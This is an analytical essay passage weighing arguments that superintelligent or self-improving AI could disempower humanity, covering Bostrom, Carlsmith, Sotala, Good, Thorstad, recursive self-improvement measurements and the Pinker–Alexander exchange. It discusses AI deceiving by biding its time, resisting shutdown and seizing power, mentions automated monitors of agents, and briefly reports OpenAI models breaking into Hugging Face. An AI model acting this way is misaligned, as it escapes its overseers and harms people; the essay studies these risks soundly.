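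The lack of a second attempt matters at least as much. Adler's review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve the problem by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did by jumping off hilltops, sometimes fatally, until somebody had a plane that a pilot could control. But a crash left other people alive to try again, and they expect a failed attempt at superintelligence to kill everyone. They still want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, though not yet.

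None of these features is unique on its own. Human enemies also plan and adapt. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses historical analogies to argue that an agent with a decisive edge can make formal checks and balances irrelevant. If the analogies hold, superintelligence would be an extreme case of a familiar danger. The internet has no will, yet it too may be hard to shut down, as Bostrom himself suggests when he asks where its off-switch is. An engineered plague that killed everyone would also leave no second attempt, though its makers couldn't count on it to seek out survivors. Superintelligence would be new in combining all these features in one adversary, along with abilities that no human enemy has ever had.

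### Which premises need superintelligence

Orthogonality and the premise about training both apply to machines of nearly any ability, and some of the clearest evidence for the second comes from small experiments like the one with the coin. Greater ability makes a wrong goal more dangerous and easier to hide, but less capable machines can have wrong goals too.

Instrumental convergence is a matter of degree. To have a reason to resist shutdown, a system needs to understand only that somebody may switch it off and that it will then fail at its task. But Bostrom concedes that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons, which is why he writes mainly about superintelligence. He adds that an agent without easy ways of obtaining and using resources may find that expansion isn't worth the effort, and that powerful rivals complicate its incentives in ways nobody fully understands.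 A paperclip machine of human ability, in a world full of police, banks and competitors, might make the most paperclips by doing business fairly honestly.

Decisive strategic advantage is the premise that requires superintelligence, or something close to it, because it is hard to see how else a single machine could beat the rest of the world combined. But a disaster could happen without that advantage if many machines contributed to it, or if it were smaller in scale.

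The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lets many machines share the work. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts less weight than earlier writing on sudden leaps in capability, on machines that improve themselves and on one actor dominating the world. Carlsmith asks for systems that can make and carry out plans and that understand their own situation. They must also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, engineering, persuasion and military or political strategy as examples. His argument then goes roughly like this:

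- It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
- Some of them will be misaligned and will seek power in order to achieve their goals.
- Their power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of all humanity.
- That would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith attaches a probability to each of his premises, so readers who disagree with him can see exactly where.

The systems Carlsmith describes need not be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, because they could be brilliant strategists and still fail at something a child can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect this unevenness even from the most capable AI, so we can't infer much about the rest of a system's abilities from a silly mistake or an excellent test score. Carlsmith's argument requires less than superintelligence, but it still requires AI that is superhuman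 at something important.

Because Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume superintelligence, it is weaker at the step from power-seeking to disempowerment. If a superintelligence wanted to defeat humanity, and if its power matched its intelligence, it would probably succeed. Many systems that are only excellent at strategy might come into conflict with one another or alarm people into shutting them down. Someone can therefore accept most of Carlsmith's premises and still doubt that humanity would be permanently disempowered.

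Kaj Sotala, who also researches AI risk, sets a lower threshold. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he defines a "major strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI with this advantage could still lose. Sotala imagines one that acts too early and causes "merely" hundreds of millions of deaths. An AI that destroyed both humanity and itself in the same attack would not have had a decisive advantage either, but the attack would still be a catastrophe.

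Bostrom's machine waits until it is sure to win, but an AI might have good reasons to act earlier if a more powerful AI could take over while it waits. Sotala suggests that a machine might break with its makers only to become independent enough to withstand such a takeover, not to rule the world. How powerful it has to be before it tries depends on its goals and its rivals.

The full chapter, Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers potentially catastrophic capabilities that could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Even a decisive advantage could develop gradually. In one of the four routes to it in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), AI systems make up a growing share of the economy and people have increasing reason to hand control over to them.

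Sotala makes catastrophe more plausible, but he also weakens the claim that humanity would not survive its first failure. An AI that attacked too early and lost would kill a great many people, and the survivors would know what had happened and could try to prevent it from happening again. Without superintelligence, the argument still supports a risk of catastrophe, and Carlsmith's version supports some risk of permanent disempowerment. But the argument gives much less reason to expect that the first mistake will kill everyone.

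### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Some philosophers think the argument fails even if superintelligence arrives. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce it to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise requires "general intelligence", while the second requires only "instrumental intelligence", which is skill at finding means to a given end. Because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, they conclude that the argument is invalid.

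A chess program finds good moves far better than any person does, but it doesn't try to bribe its opponent or keep anyone from unplugging it, because these things lie outside the game. A machine that could defeat humanity would have to reason beyond the task its makers set. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine could do this and still be unable to question whether its goal, such as making paperclips, is worth pursuing.

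Bostrom's definition of intelligence suggests a reply. He means skill at prediction and planning in general, which for a machine that makes paperclips would cover anything that affects the number of paperclips, including bribery and power cables. Whether paperclips are worth making doesn't affect their number, so a machine could be superb at planning without that question ever changing its behavior. It might understand moral philosophy perfectly well without acting on it, as a con man can understand honesty without being honest. If somebody proposed a better goal, the machine would judge the proposal by its existing goal, and by that standard adopting a new one would nearly always be a mistake. Bostrom does list exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

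This reply seems to me right about validity, in that one meaning of "intelligence" can serve in both premises.

The orthogonality thesis does not establish that the machines people build will have terrible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that an intelligent machine *could* have such goals and then writing as if they had shown that it probably would. Bostrom says in his footnotes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. He adds that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but he wrote that in 2012, before developers trained their leading systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

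Müller and Cannon reject the case for extinction, but they accept that instrumental AI could cause "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly. They deny only that superintelligence would be the reason for that damage, so their argument does not rule out catastrophe.

### Cegłowski's attack on the premises

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, criticized the argument more broadly in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. The written version, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), finds six premises in Bostrom's book: thinking minds exist, the brain is ordinary matter, minds much better than ours are possible, computers can still become much faster, an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself.

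Cegłowski accepts much of this. He points out that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and that someone who had seen cheetahs but never a motorcycle might think nothing could go faster than a cheetah. But he found the overall argument "somewhat silly". MIRI answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

| Cegłowski's objection | MIRI's reply |
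|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and a machine without a body would have similar trouble with us | A program can trade shares, hire people, rent computers and copy itself over the internet, and people are easier to persuade than cats |
| In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus | Repeated contests favour the more intelligent side: people went from clubbing rats to poison and birth control |
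| Complex minds have complex motives, so the paperclip machine would probably write poems about paperclips | A complex system can serve a simple goal, as a corporation does when it maximises its value |
| His roommate, the smartest person he ever met, lay around playing World of Warcraft | People may be able to build machines with limited ambitions, but profits favour machines that do more |
| Children need years among other people to become intelligent, and a machine would too | A year of records from Britain's National Health Service would give a machine the equivalent of fifty thousand years of a doctor's experience |
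| Intelligence belongs to whole civilisations, and the best chip designers could not build a chip on a desert island | One rack of servers could hold villages of Einsteins who share every insight at once |

MIRI's reply to the example of Hawking's cat is convincing, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence, since people of ordinary ability hire freelancers and rent computers every day. Its reply about childhood is weaker. That reply works for medicine, where a machine can learn from millions of records, but there are no thousands of successful world takeovers to learn from, and a machine could not practise one in secret the way a Go program practises Go.

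The roommate objection is stronger than it looks. MIRI concedes that human beings don't maximise anything, and that machines might not have to either. Its reply depends much more on what companies have an incentive to build than on what intelligence is like. If that is right, people could avoid some of the danger by choosing to build machines with limited tasks, however intelligent those machines are.

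On Idle Words, Cegłowski also makes what he calls the argument from Slavic pessimism, that people who can't build a secure webcam have no hope of writing a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-modification. MIRI agrees, and replies that nobody should try and that developers should look for designs that tolerate mistakes. Cegłowski's objection is an odd one for a sceptic to raise, since it supports the premise that machines won't reliably have the goals their makers intend.

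Much of Cegłowski's talk is about the people who believe in the danger. He compares them to visitors in funny robes who have an ironclad case that a UFO is coming, and says a sensible person would distrust them even without being able to refute them. MIRI replies that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because earlier would-be flyers had failed would have lost the bet. Such suspicion is a fair reason to put less confidence in a long chain of abstract reasoning, but it doesn't show which step is wrong.

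Cegłowski's most serious complaint is that worrying about superintelligence distracts from what he considers the more pressing problem, people using AI to exploit other people. He imagines atomic scientists so preoccupied with whether their test would set the atmosphere on fire that they forgot they were also making nuclear weapons. MIRI, by contrast, expects attention to one danger to draw attention to related ones. The historical case fits MIRI's view better, since the physicists at Los Alamos did calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and nobody thinks they wasted their time. Cegłowski explains that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, which is a reason to doubt both confident predictions of doom and confident reassurance.

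### Reviews of the 2025 book

Even reviewers who were not persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's book have tended to accept part of its argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that it would be "game over" if people built an AI that was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, could carry out long-term plans, and didn't specifically prefer us to live happily. The reviewer complains that the book does too little to spell out and defend its other assumptions. The condition about preferences matters most, because Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that training would fail to make the machine care about us.

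*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* reports that the book left its reviewer more worried but "definitely" not convinced. The reviewer found the book's two authors sincere, partly because their proposal threatens technology companies' profits. That counts against Ball's view that the industry imposed the story of doom, at least in their case.

Critics had been attacking Yudkowsky's views on training since before the book came out. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a podcast, argues that people acquire their values through a fairly simple process, on principles similar to those behind current AI. If so, training might give a machine values much like ours. Both sides often argue by analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people invented contraception, which suggests that a process can shape a mind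 without making it want what the process selected for. Dog breeding suggests the opposite, because breeders choose the traits they want and mostly get them. A defender of the book can answer that breeders start with an animal whose character they already know. Dogs have also never become cleverer than their breeders, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, makes the harshest charge against this argument, that no evidence could disprove it. The three have a stake in the answer, since they published the piece on the website of their company, Mechanize, and write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. But the charge has some force, because believers can cite an AI's misbehavior in a test as evidence that it has the wrong goals, and if it behaves well, they can say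 it is biding its time.

The treacherous turn justifies that second response only for a machine that can plan a deception and keep it up. For weaker systems, good behaviour in varied and unfamiliar situations should count as evidence that training works, and those who accept the argument should say in advance how much good behaviour would change their minds. Bad behaviour should count as evidence too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face long before they had anything like a decisive advantage, so whatever was wrong with their goals, they were not waiting for one.

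## Whether AI that improves AI would lead quickly to superintelligence

A machine can prevail over everybody else combined only if it gets far ahead, which is hard while its rivals are improving at about the same speed. People who fear superintelligence most therefore tend to expect progress to become sudden at some point, based on an argument from 1965.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human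 intelligence far behind. In a passage that Gizmodo reprints, he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good was hopeful about this, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed forecasts.

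Those who expect catastrophe to come from superintelligence adopted Good's mechanism but not his optimism. If human researchers have to make every improvement, AI should pass through many intermediate stages, each with its own accidents and repairs, and any laboratory that makes a breakthrough will have competitors close behind. If AI makes the improvements, a system about as good as a human AI researcher might produce a superintelligence before anyone has learned to control the first system. A lead of a few months could then become a decisive strategic advantage. Without Good's argument, superintelligence might still arrive, but there would be much less reason to expect it to arrive suddenly.

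AI that improves AI is now usually called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better still. People disagree about what counts. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Musk and others use the term whenever a model's abilities help to improve models, while two writers at Anthropic reserve it for a process that needs no people. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether self-improvement has begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can involve a whole laboratory of people, AI agents and computers, and doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

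### A model with one equation

The simplest model of the loop is a single equation:

dA/dt = c·A^r

A is capability and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c sets the general pace, and r is the return on capability, meaning that a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by about r%. In the table, A starts at 1, c is 0.5 a year, and A = 100 is a stand-in for superintelligence.

| r | A after one year | A after two years | A after four years | Time to reach 100 | Time from 50 to 100 |
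|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 years | About 12 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 9.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | No limit | 3.6 years | 2 months |

These numbers are illustrative, since capability has no natural unit and 100 is arbitrary. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so A grows without bound as year four approaches.

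Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, points out in a post that nothing real grows without bound. It then rules out any growth faster than exponential, but this doesn't follow, because growth could outrun an exponential for a while and then hit a limit. The important question is whether that limit lies just above human ability or far beyond it, which can't be determined from the equation.

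The last column matters most for safety. With r = 1.5, people would have two months between a machine half as capable as a superintelligence and the superintelligence, and with r = 0.5 they would have about twelve years. They might not know which case they were in, because the three values of A after one year are too close for any existing measure of AI to distinguish reliably.

Spending more money doesn't turn one case into another either, because doubling c halves every time in the table but doesn't change r. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model, built around a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, gains build on themselves. If it leads to less than one, they die away. Progress can be fast even when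 gains die away, and self-amplifying progress can look ordinary at first.

The dispute is therefore over the value of r and whether it stays the same once AI research runs short of something it needs. Yudkowsky, who has written at length on Good's argument, described this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and called it an open problem.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad makes the best-known philosophical case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its defenders assume a kind of growth with far too little support.

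One of his reasons is diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. There is good evidence for this outside AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more effort to keep growing at a steady rate. In the model, that means r is well below 1. Another reason is bottlenecks, since one slow step can hold up a process however fast the others become.

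Thorstad also argues that there is little evidence for sustained acceleration. His main example is Bostrom's argument about "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might fall as the system improves, because machines had been doubling in power every 18 months or so. If each step gets easier in proportion to the machine's ability, and the machine does the work, r would be 2. Thorstad replies that only the hardware doubled. Intelligence grew much more slowly, and each increase in computing power produced less of it than the last, according to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of his paper. That would mean recalcitrance was rising.

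I think Thorstad wins this exchange about Bostrom's evidence, but an intelligence explosion is still possible despite diminishing returns. Better AI, unlike better tractors, can do research on its own technology. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate r by adding the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, which is normally below 1, to the effect of the extra research that more capable AI can do. If the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.7, r is 1.1 and growth speeds up, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

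The claim that intelligence has grown slowly also depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess rating that rises by the same number of points with each doubling of computing power looks like a diminishing return, but another scale could make the same games look like steady or accelerating progress. It is more useful to measure how much extra research a better machine can do, because that doesn't depend on how intelligence is scored.

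*Rebooting the singularity*, a direct reply to critics such as Thorstad, defends a more modest hypothesis. It predicts a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, whether or not they become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is easier to defend but lends less support to the superintelligence-centred picture, because a decade of very fast progress could transform the world without producing a machine that nobody can oppose.

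### What could slow the loop

Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that procedure eventually needs no computing power at all, training will still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress is fast until the unimproved procedure accounts for most of the computing power still needed. Programmers call the same idea Amdahl's law. Anthropic had a similar problem when Claude began to write most of the company's code and human review became the slowest step, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

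Experiments probably constrain progress more than review does. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. A million AI researchers working nonstop would have to wait for the same chips. They might need fewer experiments if they chose them better, but the one attempt to estimate how far talent can replace computing power was inconclusive.

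Some improvements also help only very large models. At the extreme, an AI could discover a powerful new training method and gain almost nothing from it until someone built a bigger data centre. But researchers may have found mostly methods of this kind because they were building bigger data centres anyway and had no reason to look for others.

Money can ease some of these bottlenecks. More capable AI earns more, and its makers can spend the income on chips and data to improve it further. But this feedback loop is limited by the pace of construction, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

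Time also limits how quickly AI can improve AI, because an improvement speeds up research only after somebody has built it into a working successor. If each improvement leads to 1.5 more and a cycle takes six months, Burtsev's model implies that gains can multiply by at most about 2.25 a year, however much computing power the laboratory has. That is fast, but much too slow for a machine to become superintelligent overnight. A shorter cycle would raise the limit.

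Burtsev also shows that the self-improvement loop can close across several laboratories even when it doesn't close within any one of them. Laboratories read each other's work, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so an improvement at one can lead to advances at others that then help the first. An intelligence explosion of this sort would still be frightening, but it would have no clear leader and would not obviously give one machine a decisive strategic advantage.

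An intelligence explosion might not produce superintelligence. AI can check its own work when it makes a program run faster or proves a theorem, so it can practise such tasks over and over, but it has no similar way to check whether it has judged a political crisis well. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in these "narrow" skills more likely in the near term than a broad one. The result could be an AI that is exceptional at software and mathematics but mediocre elsewhere, which would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

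### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but performed none of it at AL5.

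The rise is dramatic, but Anthropic was rating itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company drew on internal records such as Slack messages, and that it acknowledges the industry has no standard method and using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. More importantly, the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and contribute little if the tasks that determine how good the next model is were all in the other three quarters.

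OpenAI's figures, published on 18 November, show that its agents are much better at some research tasks than others. The agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. The agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

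OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas came from. Researchers on the main stage of training credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them said they had worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, in conversation with the company's coding assistant, Codex. One said that the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Several complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce slop, although one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

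*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot in an orchard that picks the low-hanging fruit first, so their early gains are a poor guide to how much they can achieve. METR tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each one-percent gain taking roughly 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that six AI models, starting from a highly optimised version with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions. Because the easy improvements had already been made, the result is better evidence of how AI handles the hard ones that remain than of how it would perform across AI research as a whole.

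The most literal kind of self-improvement, in which a model edits its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), has made the least progress. In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported that a model had done this. Its best edit raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Wen (2026) surveys the wider research in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds systems that keep useful changes, and a few that get better at making them, but none that improves itself at a reliably accelerating rate.

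### Whether the loop is feeding itself

The best evidence that AI has sped up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The eleven-week assessment drew on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain. It found no conclusive sign of an obstacle that would slow progress over the next year.

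Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence for the estimate, saying that rivals might copy the techniques. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure.

Even if METR's figures are right, a faster pace isn't an explosion. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That could be a one-time increase, like any good new tool provides. To show that the process is self-reinforcing, someone would have to show that each generation of AI adds enough to the pace to make the next generation add more.

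Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The speed at which training methods improve, divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
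- The number of index points that better methods yield, which is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The proportion by which one extra index point raises research effort.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research effort at least about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

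To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineers' labour is only one part of research.

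The estimate is only slightly reassuring, because it averages over all 16 points and the gains have almost certainly been larger lately. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, which is over the threshold. The calculation could also set the threshold too low. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. In the METR note, two of them say they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out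 a long and rapid acceleration.

The staff reports deserve particular suspicion. In May, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and objected that a survey of the company's staff had too few respondents, and questions too badly framed, to show much about the risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. Good made a similar simplification when he described the intelligence explosion as coming after a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. AI that was only very good at AI research could set one off, perhaps while people were still doing part of the work.

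If Anthropic's engineers are really four times as productive but its models improve only 1.9 times as fast, something other than engineering is holding progress back, as Thorstad would expect. If the engineers are exaggerating, the bottleneck may be less severe than the figures suggest, but the evidence that AI has made them much faster is also weaker.

### The dangers that remain if progress is steady

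Steady progress can still be fast. In the table, the r = 1 case reaches 100 in about nine years. A superintelligence that arrived this way could just as easily have the wrong goals and the same reasons to resist correction. But its makers would have had years of experience with somewhat weaker machines and seen some of them fail, and the makers' rivals would have machines nearly as good. That weakens the claims that one machine will prevail over all others and that the first serious failure will be the last. Seeing earlier failures helps only if people act on them, and parliaments and regulators may not act quickly enough even with a doubling every 1.4 years.

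A steady path also concentrates power. Anthropic has described a future in which people keep directing AI research while efficiency keeps rising, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The Decoder reports that the dangers Anthropic sees in that future include authoritarian surveillance and manipulation campaigns aimed at individuals. Neither requires superintelligence, since the people giving the orders supply the goals. A terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen doesn't depend on r either. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people could still misuse the systems that already exist.

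People could also lose track of what their AI systems are doing without a sudden leap in capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of losing control. Automated systems already do much of the checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that they made over a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human.

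## Predictions that superhuman AI is far off, checked against the record

A sudden intelligence explosion and a decade of steady progress would both end with machines that surpass people. Many sceptics doubt that present research leads there, or that anyone now alive will see it. Musk's missed dates don't prove them right, so their own claims need checking too. Four of these come up repeatedly:

1. Intelligence isn't a single quantity, so nobody can simply build more of it.
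2. High scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, don't show real ability.
3. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the wrong kind of machine.
4. Nobody knows how to build the right kind.

Some sceptics also gave dates, or named things that the next AI systems would still be unable to do.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

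The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted predictions of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to defend his view in a public debate. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario with one ending in which a superintelligence kills everyone. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine.

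Pinker objects that these scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans to clever ones and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however clever it is.

The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly criticizes comparing AI models to schoolchildren, with GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a "smart high schooler". (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, numbered in order of release.) The comparison assumes that the steps between school grades are distances along one line, but they may only be changes that human children happen to go through in order.

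Alexander answered in his own open letter that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He cites a 2017 joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because every object is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across tests from grammar to software engineering.

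That finding is evidence against the view that AI skills improve independently of one another. But later models have had more data and computing power than earlier ones, so nearly all their scores have risen together. This would produce a strong common factor even if the underlying abilities were quite separate. Alexander also argues that a machine that keeps improving will eventually beat people even at the things it is relatively bad at, but this is true only if it keeps improving at those things too.

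The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity, since separate abilities like Bostrom's six superpowers would also support it. Forecasts of when a dangerous machine will arrive depend much more on having a proper scale for measuring intelligence. Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer, because a machine developing a new weapon or medicine would still have to wait for test results.

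### Pinker's statements since 2019

According to Alexander, Pinker has thought it implausible at each stage, beginning with GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would get more intelligent than it was. The clearest case is from 2022, when the two took part in a long email exchange. In *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. Alexander predicted that they would stop, and GPT-4 was able to solve the trophy problem.

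In 2023, Pinker pointed out that AI systems couldn't infer that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander treats this as the same mistake for the third time. That is a little unfair, because someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect a lot of improvement.

Whether Pinker was wrong about that depends on the measure. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's estimates of the longest software tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024, which is exponential growth. Epoch AI reports that the frontier score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is closer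 to a straight line. The two measures show different growth patterns for the same systems, so Pinker's complaint that intelligence has no natural unit has some merit. But neither measure supports the prediction that AI would stay roughly where it was.

Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to a Chinese account of his first letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*. He takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He therefore thinks AI could do serious harm, and rejects only accounts of that harm that centre on superintelligence.

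Pinker's second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November 2026, opens with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*. Pinker observes that *AI 2027* gives 2027, then about six weeks away, as the most likely year, and that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. But 2027 was the most likely year for the AI to arrive, and people die in mid-2030 in the scene Pinker quotes. Pinker acknowledges that the median forecasts were later than 2027.

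Alexander's own forecast is more cautious than the scenario. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and in *My AI Opinions* (2026) he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 passes without AGI, the outcome he considered three times as likely will have happened.

In the scene, the superintelligence kills people with a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. It supplies the motive, the patience and the coordination, but people could use engineered diseases and drones against each other without it.

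### What the test scores measure

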